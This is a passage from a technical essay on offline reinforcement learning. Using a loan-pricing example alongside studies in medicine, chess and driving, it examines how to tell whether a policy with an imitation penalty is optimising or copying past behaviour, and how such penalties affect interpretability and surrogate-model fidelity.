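Removing the previous rate from the inputs prevents this, but staff may have had good reasons to consider it. Wen and colleagues instead train the network to discard information about the previous action unless it also helps to predict the next one. *GABRIL* (2025) guides a clone towards the relevant parts of an image using records of where people looked. Inputs other than past actions can also mislead a policy. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to find a cup by looking for the bowl that always stood next to it during training.

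### Tests for copying

The easiest test is to report profit and penalty separately throughout training. In the lender example, this would show that profit rose by $3.04 and that the rest of the improvement came from a smaller penalty. It would not show whether the profit estimate is right, or how much a policy that only copied past behaviour would have earned.

For that, the lender needs a clone trained on the same records with the same inputs and judged over the same period. *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models* (Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2024) uses a single setting to move training from pure cloning, at 1, to pure optimisation, at 0. A designer can then train both policies with the same network, so a difference between them does not come from the network's design. On a collection of 132 robot-control tasks, the paper's optimising policies outperformed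 strong clones.

A policy that only matches its clone may still be optimising. In Rhee's first comparison, which used one common reward, neither the clone nor two cautious learning methods showed a clear gain over doctors. Rhee points out that more than 80% of patients with an irregular heartbeat already received the recommended type of drug, which left little room for improvement. Beating the clone doesn't prove that a policy is optimising its reward either, since the policy trained with zero reward on the medium Hopper records beat the clone by 41 points.

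Training with several values of λ can help show whether the penalty is keeping the policy close to past behaviour. In the lender example, the rate should rise from 10.4% to 11%, 12% and 14% as λ falls from 9 to 3, 1 and 0. If it stays near 10% even when λ is 0, the penalty cannot be the reason. Either the estimated profit peaks near the old rate, or training began there and never moved away. Starting training from a different rate can help tell which. The lender should also measure profit on loans not used in training. Even then, the result is ambiguous if profit stays flat as λ falls, because weakening the penalty also gains nothing when the recorded behaviour was already good, as Asadulaev and colleagues found with robots.

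Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as well as the true one. A lender can do this by shuffling the profit figures among its loans while keeping each applicant matched with the rate staff quoted. This breaks the link between rates and profit without changing the average or spread of profit. Replacing every profit with zero is simpler, but it fails for methods such as TD3+BC that scale the penalty by the average value of Q, because Q would also be zero. The lender should shuffle several times and compare all the resulting policies by their real profit.

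If policies trained on shuffled profits earn as much as the one trained on real profits, the profit data contributed nothing. Li and colleagues also use this comparison to rate the records. They divide the best achievable score by the gap between it and the score of the worst wrong-reward policy. With 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give a rating of about 12 for the medium Hopper records and 1.7 for the medium-expert HalfCheetah records. A high rating means that the records alone are enough to produce good behaviour, so good behaviour is weak evidence of optimisation. However, passing the shuffling test shows only that a policy uses the profit data. If customers who accept high rates do so for reasons missing from the file, the policy will have learned a misleading pattern and will still pass.

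The lender can also change a cost in the profit calculation and retrain the program on the same records. Suppose an extra cost on every accepted loan raises the most profitable rate from 14% to 16%. A policy that only copies past rates will not react, but an optimising policy should raise its rate by 1 − w times the two-point increase, where w is the imitation share. That is 0.2 points with λ at 9 and a full point with λ at 1. A strongly penalised policy should therefore respond only slightly, and the lender can compare its response with the predicted one.

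It is useful to include a change that should have no effect. A cost on every application, whether or not the applicant accepts, lowers profit equally at all rates and leaves the best rate at 14%. If the program's rate changes anyway, something is wrong. (If λ depends on average profit, the lender has to hold it fixed for this test.)

As a related check, Gottesman and colleagues suggest changing the finished policy's inputs to see whether its recommendations change as expected. This is quicker because it requires no retraining, but it can miss a copy. If staff used to raise rates when capital became expensive, a policy that copies them will do the same when the tester raises the cost of capital in its inputs. The tester therefore needs to try a change that staff ignored or handled badly. Even a correct response shows only that the policy moves rates in the right direction, not that the rates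 are right.

The last test uses cases where staff are known to have made mistakes. Suppose one branch used an outdated rate card and charged 6% where 14% would have been best. A copy would also charge 6%, while an optimising policy with λ at 9 would charge 6.8%. The test can tell the two apart, but both rates are far too low, so it also checks whether the penalty is too strong. The mistakes should be ones that staff could have recognised at the time. A low rate quoted just before an unexpected rise in defaults may have been reasonable, and no policy could be expected to correct it. Known mistakes are also likely to be few and unusual, so success on them does not guarantee success elsewhere.

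### Small averages and large changes

The opposite error is to conclude that a policy is copying because its decisions are close to past ones on average. A mean squared deviation of 1 can mean that the lender moved every rate by one percentage point, or that it left 99% of rates alone and moved the other 1% by ten points. In the second case, it may be charging a few customers 20% instead of 10%. The average absolute deviation distinguishes the two policies, but it makes the second look safer, at 0.1 points compared with 1 point for the first.

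A learned policy may depart most from past behaviour in the cases that matter most. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the most severely ill patients. Doctors nearly always treated these patients aggressively, and many died anyway, so the program had little evidence about withholding treatment and many examples of treatment followed by death. If such patients are a small share of the total, changes in their treatment would barely affect the average deviation. Gottesman and colleagues suggest finding which patient features best predict disagreement between the program and the doctor. A lender can do the same for applicants, and also report the largest changes, the share of rates that did not change, and the results for each customer group.

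Small changes can also raise profit a lot. If k is 200 instead of 2 and the best rate is four points away, moving the rate half a point towards it adds $375 per application. Khraishi and Okhrati's loan prices stayed fairly close to the old ones on average but raised estimated profit by about a fifth. Prices fell much further for applicants who had turned down the lender's original offer.

A high correlation with past decisions doesn't prove copying either. If the best rate for every applicant is four points above the old one, a perfect optimiser adds four points to every rate. Its rates have a correlation of exactly 1 with the old ones, even though it has made every profitable change.

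## Does imitation make a policy easier to interpret?

A stronger penalty for departing from past behaviour makes a policy's decisions easier to predict, at least for people who know past practice, but makes the goal behind them harder to infer. It also gives each decision a simple explanation, though part of that explanation is only that staff used to do the same.

### Three kinds of understanding

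"Interpretable" can mean that people can predict what a policy will do, learn why it made a decision, or work out what objective it optimises. A branch manager who prepares customers for a quote needs to predict the rate. An applicant who disputes the rate wants a reason. A regulator may want to know whether the program is optimising only for profit. A printed rate card lets people predict the rate without explaining it or showing what the card's designers wanted.

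Penalising departure from past behaviour makes a policy easier to predict from that behaviour. Suppose the old rate is 10%, the most profitable rate is 14%, and the manager expects the program to repeat the old rate. The manager's guess is off by four percentage points with no penalty, two when the imitation share w is 0.5, and 0.4 when w is 0.9. This does not help a customer who has never seen the old rates.

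### History plus a departure

Under the single-decision formula, the departure from the old rate equals the slope of profit at the chosen rate, divided by 2λ. With λ at 9, the program charges 10.4%, where profit is still rising by $7.20 per percentage point. Dividing 7.20 by 18 gives the departure of 0.4 percentage points. When λ is large, the lender can use the slope at the old rate instead, and so explain a quote by how much profit a small increase over the old rate would add.

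The lender can also divide the departure into parts, because the slopes of separate profit components add up. Suppose that at 10.4%, one more percentage point would add $20 of interest per application, lose $9 from customers who go elsewhere and lose $3.80 from extra defaults. Dividing each figure by 18 gives +1.11, −0.50 and −0.21 points, which add up to 0.4. An underwriter who thinks the program underestimates defaults can see which figure to question. This requires a profit model with separate components, since a single value function Q gives only the total slope.

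Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, also explain a new policy by its differences from a familiar one. Their method lists only the states where the two policies usually take different actions that lead to different next states. It then uses simple rules to group these states into explanations of the form "in this situation, do A instead of B". Each change to the old policy carries a penalty, and the program looks for the best set of changes whose total penalty stays within a fixed limit, which keeps the explanation short. They demonstrated the method on a small artificial problem and a two-dimensional navigation task.

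Because an L2 penalty moves almost every applicant's rate a little, a list of the applicants whose rates changed would include nearly everyone.

### Changing only a few coefficients

A policy can treat many people differently and still be easy to compare with past practice, if all the differences have the same source. Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2022), in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems*, use this idea for treatment decisions. Their policy multiplies each of a patient's measurements, such as blood pressure and heart rate, by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the total to a probability of treatment. They estimate the coefficients that best describe standard care and then maximise

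expected outcome − λ × (sum of absolute differences between new and old coefficients)

An L1 penalty can be applied to changes in the policy's coefficients instead of changes in its decisions. As the penalty's weight λ grows, more coefficients return exactly to their old values, so doctors need to discuss only those that still differ.

An L2 penalty on decisions instead moves every coefficient the same fraction of the way from its old value to its most profitable one, provided that the old and most profitable rates are both weighted sums of the same applicant details and k is the same for everybody. With w at 0.75, each coefficient moves a quarter of the way. If the old rate card added 0.5 points per extra year of the loan and the most profitable one would add 0.9, the new policy adds 0.6. A policy with nine coefficients would usually have nine small changes to explain. The phrase "a quarter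 of the way to the most profitable rate" describes them all, but it helps only people who already understand how the program estimates that rate.

Weisenthal and colleagues tested their method on records of about 4,700 intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. The decision was whether to give drugs during a 15-minute period to raise blood pressure, and the reward was the pressure at the end. In the policy they chose, only one of the nine coefficients, the one for blood pressure, differed from standard care. They estimated that this policy would raise average final pressure from 57.5 to 59.9, just below the 60 that vital organs need.

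The change was odd because doctors tended to treat patients with lower blood pressure, but in the new policy blood pressure made almost no difference. With no penalty, the best policy would even have favoured patients with higher pressure. Weisenthal and colleagues suggest that the records may omit the cause of the low pressure. Patients with severe infections, for example, may have lower pressure and respond less to the drugs than patients who are bleeding. The reward may also be too simple, since it ignores survival. A doctor can raise these objections because the whole change is in one coefficient, and the problem would have been harder to notice if the method had spread the change over nine.

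A short explanation can still be wrong about the cause. In 500 simulated datasets, the method selected the most important measurement 97% of the time, but it also selected each of seven irrelevant measurements in 10% to 12% of datasets. These rates add up to an average of about 0.75 irrelevant measurements per explanation.

The L1 penalty in this method both keeps the policy close to standard care and limits the number of changes. *Inference for relative sparsity* (Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie, 2023) separates these tasks, using a KL penalty to control closeness and the L1 penalty to select which coefficients may differ. Its method selects those coefficients with half of the data and estimates them with the other half, so that doctors can see a valid margin of error for each change. Getting useful margins of error requires keeping the policy close to past behaviour. With no penalty,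 the best policy would always treat some patients and never treat others, which requires infinitely large coefficients that have no useful margin of error.

### Agents trained to resemble people

Game-playing programs provide the most direct evidence on how the strength of the penalty affects a policy's resemblance to people. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, note that people find the moves of superhuman programs hard to understand, even when they can query a program's analysis. They started with models that imitate human chess players and added a search that looks ahead for better moves. One setting controls how closely the search keeps to the imitation model and in effect acts as the weight on a KL penalty.

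The table shows how often the program's preferred move matched the human's. The ratings measure the players' strength, and 1900 is the strongest group.

| Pull towards the imitation model | Players rated 1100 | Players rated 1500 | Players rated 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% |
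| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% |

Some optimisation made the program more like the people it imitated, and the best amount was larger for stronger players. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan further ahead, so a model without search misses part of how they choose moves. In professional Go games, the program matched 57.8% of human moves with imitation alone, 58.5% with some optimisation, and 57.1% with more. Some settings also won more than 90% of games against the imitation model while matching human moves more often than it did.

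By the same reasoning, if a lender's staff were trying to make money, a policy with a moderate profit term might resemble them more than a clone does. Nobody has tested this for loans. Staff who followed a rate card without thinking about profit would be more like the weaker chess players.

Agreement with human moves is only an indirect measure of whether people can predict the program. Someone who always guesses the recorded human move will be right as often as the table shows, but observers might do better by learning the program's habits, or worse by misjudging what a human would play. Agreement was also only about one percentage point higher, at most, than with imitation alone. The more useful result is that the program became much stronger without becoming less like human players.

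Jacob and colleagues then extended the method to Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances and move at the same time. In a version of the game without messages between players, their new algorithm, piKL-hedge, predicted human moves as accurately as imitation did and played substantially better.

Driving studies give similar results. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* reported that penalising departure from human driving made simulated cars more human-like and better at coordinating with recorded traffic. That study used only 200 traffic scenes and 140 million simulated steps, while the 2026 follow-up by Cornelisse and colleagues used 20 billion steps. In the follow-up, cars trained to stay close to a policy cloned from 30 minutes of driving data had fewer collisions than cars trained without this anchor, and reached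 their destinations safely about as often (96.8% of runs compared with 96.7%). In one example, a car without the anchor drove through narrow gaps, while an anchored car waited for others to pass.

A driver would probably find the waiting car easier to anticipate. But the other vehicles in these tests followed recorded paths, so nobody had to predict what the program would do. The tests also measured how the program behaved, not whether people understood why.

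### One rate, several goals

Suppose a regulator sees that the program charges 12% where staff used to charge 10%. The most profitable rate could be 14% with an imitation share of 1/2, 16% with a share of 2/3, or 12% with no penalty at all. In general,

most profitable rate = h + (a − h) / (1 − w)

so any rate from 12% upwards is possible. Publishing λ narrows the range less than it might seem. If λ is 1, a two-point departure means that profit is still rising by $4 per point at 12%. It peaks at 14% if the curvature k is 2, but at 16% if k is 1. The departure therefore reveals the slope of profit at the chosen rate but not the location of its peak.

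Even if the regulator could see the reward for every possible rate, it might not be able to tell a lender with a penalty from one without. With k at 2, λ at 1 and the profit peak at 14%, profit minus the penalty is another parabola, with its peak at 12% and a curvature of 4. A lender with no penalty whose profit had that shape would have the same reward, apart from a constant. The regulator has to see profit and penalty separately to distinguish the two.

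A strong pull toward past behaviour also magnifies small errors when inferring the target. With w at 0.9, the formula multiplies the departure from the old rate by ten. If the lender rounds 10.4% to 10.5%, the inferred target is 15% instead of 14%. If the lender rounds to the nearest quarter point, the true target behind a 10.5% rate could be anywhere from 13.75% to 16.25%. Overestimating the old rate by 0.1 points would lower the inferred target by 0.9 points. Increasing λ therefore makes the target harder to infer, even though it makes the rate easier to predict.

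The lender can remove much of this ambiguity by retraining the program with h raised by one point for a random group of applicants, leaving their profit data unchanged. If the group's rates rise by half a point, w is 0.5, and the formula gives the target. An outside observer can't run this experiment, and comparing applicants whose old rates already differed is a poor substitute, because staff may have had good reasons for charging them differently.

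Goals can be ambiguous even without an imitation penalty, since different rewards can lead to the same best policy. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use this fact to make rewards easier to read. They add differences in potentials, which leave the best policy unchanged, to find an equivalent reward whose values are mostly near zero or change smoothly. On a 10-by-10 grid, this recovered a simple reward for reaching a goal from deliberately disguised versions. Rewards learned from demonstrations or from comparisons of behaviour remained noisy. They think the remaining noise in the rewards learned from comparisons probably reflects real errors.

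Their method cannot remove an imitation penalty, because the penalty is not a difference in potentials. It also cannot separate profit from the penalty once both are part of a single parabola. It would be more useful for simplifying the profit term after the lender has removed the penalty.

Another approach is to guess the objective and check whether the decisions serve it. In *Learning to Manage Investment Portfolios beyond Simple Utility Functions*, Scholl, Mahfouz and colleagues (2025) tested whether US mutual funds behave as if they were balancing risk against return. They measured how close each fund came to the best possible balance, calculated with hindsight, and compared this closeness with that of random portfolios of the same style. The test found signs of optimising in 90.4% of growth funds and 67.0% of value funds. The highest proportion was among S&P 500 index funds, at 95.5%,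 although these funds are meant to copy a published list of shares. Decisions can therefore serve an objective well because they copy something good, and the test cannot distinguish such copying from pursuing the objective directly.

### Reasons missing from the records

The largest part of an explanation for the program's decision may be that staff used to charge 10%, but that doesn't explain why they did. If staff charged an applicant 10% because she mentioned a rival's offer, and nobody wrote that down, no analysis of the program can recover the reason.

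Familiar decisions can also make people think they understand the program better than they do. Suppose staff added two points to loans on old cars because borrowers often stopped paying when their cars broke down. The program adds nearly the same amount, and a manager assumes it does so for the same reason. A new law then requires sellers to repair old cars, which removes the extra risk, so staff would drop the surcharge. But if the lender retrains the program with up-to-date profit estimates and the old h, and w is 0.9, the program still adds 1.8 points. The manager, whose predictions had been accurate for years, would wrongly expect the surcharge to disappear.

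### Simple models that learn only the history

Researchers often explain a complex policy by fitting a simpler model, called a surrogate, and reading that instead. The surrogate might be a short decision tree. They then report its *fidelity*, or how closely it matches the policy. For numerical decisions, a natural measure is R², the share of the variation in the policy's decisions that the surrogate reproduces.

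Under an imitation penalty, a surrogate can achieve high fidelity by learning only past practice. Suppose a lender sets credit limits, and that its old limits had a standard deviation of $10,000. The program's departures from them average zero, have a standard deviation of $2,000 and are unrelated to the old limits. In thousands of dollars, the variances are 100 and 4. A surrogate that reproduces every old limit and ignores every departure has an R² of

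100 / (100 + 4) ≈ 0.96

It looks like an excellent explanation of the new policy, but it contains nothing new about it.

The lender should therefore measure fidelity on the departures. It can subtract the old limit from both the policy's decision and the surrogate's, and calculate

departure fidelity = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared departure)

A surrogate that copies history scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. In this example, the two measures compare as follows.

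| Overall R² | Departure fidelity |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.30 |
| 0.96 | about 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 0.999 | 0.97 |

A surrogate with an R² of 0.98 misses about half of what the program changed, and one with an R² of 0.95 predicts the program's output less accurately than the old limits do.

Increasing λ raises overall fidelity, the ordinary measure, even further. If w rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the departures shrink to a fifth of their size and their variance falls from 4 to 0.16. The surrogate that copies history then has an R² of 0.998. A researcher who tested several penalty weights and reported only overall fidelity would conclude that stronger imitation improved interpretability, even if the surrogates explained none of the departures.

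Fund portfolios provide a real example of how well history alone can do. Scholl and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the holdings of 1,436 funds and compared it with the simple rule of repeating each fund's previous holdings. On their main measure of replication error, the model scored 0.061 and the simple rule 0.063. The model did better at matching the number of shares held and how concentrated the portfolios were. But its error in predicting how much each fund traded was about three times that of the simple rule, which assumes that nobody trades at all. Trades are the departures in this setting, so the headline measure hid the model's weakness where it mattered most. (These are records of human managers' decisions, and no policy with an imitation penalty is involved.)

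### What current tools can explain

In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) fitted a simple linear policy to a trading program that could bet on a price rising or falling, or stay out. The coefficients revealed a clear rule of buying when there are more buy orders than sell orders at the best price, and selling when the reverse is true. Standard measures of feature importance had not revealed this rule because they rated most inputs as important. The simple policy earned satisfactory returns compared with the original, though the rule is profitable only if trading is free.

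Besides copying actions, the method uses the advantage of each action, which is the reward it adds compared with the program's usual choice, to focus the surrogate on high-stakes decisions. Using the advantage raised average performance in a pole-balancing task and made it more consistent. Copying alone was enough in a task where small mistakes mattered less.

For a policy with an imitation penalty, that focus could make departures from past behaviour harder to explain. With λ at 9, charging the old 10% instead of 10.4% lowers the penalised reward by only $1.60 per application, so training a surrogate on that reward puts little weight on reproducing the difference. Measuring advantage by profit alone raises the figure to $3.04, which is still small compared with a profit of several hundred dollars. The method was also built for a limited set of actions, whereas a loan rate can take many values.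 The trading program had no imitation penalty, so the study did not test the method with one.

*SILVER*, another method from 2025, uses *Shapley values*, which divide a program's output among its inputs. Each input's share is its average effect when the inputs are added in every possible order. As Qian and Zhao (2026) describe it in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, the original method groups situations with similar Shapley values, finds points on the borders between the groups, and fits a linear formula to those points. This assumes a small number of clear inputs and only two actions. With more actions, a border point may lie close to several groups, and the program's action can no longer be inferred from the point's position. Qian and Zhao's version therefore runs the program at each border point to see which action it takes.

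*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fits surrogates to all the situations the program visits in 1,000 runs, instead of to the border points. In two video games, decision trees and logistic regression retained most of the original programs' scores. Linear regression did worse, and its score fell almost to zero in the game with 18 actions.

Some of Qian and colleagues' results show why fidelity needs a baseline. One program took the same action throughout in both games, so every surrogate matched it perfectly without explaining anything. In a simulated moon landing, a decision tree agreed with the original program in 78% of situations and logistic regression in 73%, but the tree earned 46% of the program's score and logistic regression earned 198%. A few disagreements at critical moments can affect the score more than many harmless ones, so they treat fidelity as a secondary measure. But a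 surrogate that scores twice as high as the original program is also a poor guide to how that program behaves.

They also asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree would choose, and recorded their accuracy, speed and trust. The accuracy score compares people's answers with the tree's output instead of the original program's, so a participant could get a perfect score even if the tree described the program poorly. With a loan surrogate that copies past behaviour, people might do very well on such a test and learn only the old rate card.

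Shapley values would help with this problem because the values for a sum equal the sum of the values for its parts, though none of these studies uses this property in this way. A lender with a model of h can calculate one set of Shapley values for the old rate and another for the departure from it. Suppose a good credit score lowers an applicant's rate by 1.5 points. The calculation might show that past practice accounts for a reduction of 1.6 points and that the profit term adds back 0.1. An ordinary analysis would show only the 1.5-point reduction, so the staff's habit would look like an effect of the new program.

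A designer can also avoid surrogates by training a simple policy from the start. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, train decision trees with at most 16 endpoints directly on the reward. Across 17 simulated tasks, these trees were competitive with trees that imitated a neural network, but results varied by task. The directly trained trees did better on one pole-balancing task (494 against 367) and worse on a pendulum task (−628 against −207, where scores closer to zero are better).

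A lender could keep its old rate card and add a small decision tree that raises or lowers the rates. The tree would be the actual rule for the changes rather than an approximation of it, so fidelity would not be an issue. The changes would be easy to read even if the old rates were complicated, but the tree would not show why the old rates were set as they were.

### Varying the penalty and testing people

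None of the studies described here varies the weight of an L2 penalty and measures how well people understand the resulting policies. Jacob and colleagues vary the weight of a similar penalty but measure agreement with human moves. Weisenthal and colleagues vary λ and count the coefficients that differ from those for standard care. This count is a reasonable measure of an explanation's length, but it does not show whether doctors understand the explanation.

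A direct test could use simulated loans, so that the researchers know the most profitable rates. They would train policies with several values of λ and show participants the old rates and some of each policy's decisions. Participants would then predict the rates for new applicants, say which applicant details caused each departure from the old rates, and choose which of several objectives the policy was pursuing. Some questions should concern applicants for whom past practice was clearly wrong, because a familiar policy is most likely to mislead participants in those cases.

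The researchers would need to compare participants' predictions with the simple guess that nothing has changed. If w is 0.9 and the best rate is four points from the old one, that guess is wrong by 0.4 points, so a participant whose predictions are also off by 0.4 points on average has shown no understanding of the new policy. If w is 0.5, the guess is wrong by two points, and the same average error of 0.4 points would suggest a good deal of understanding.
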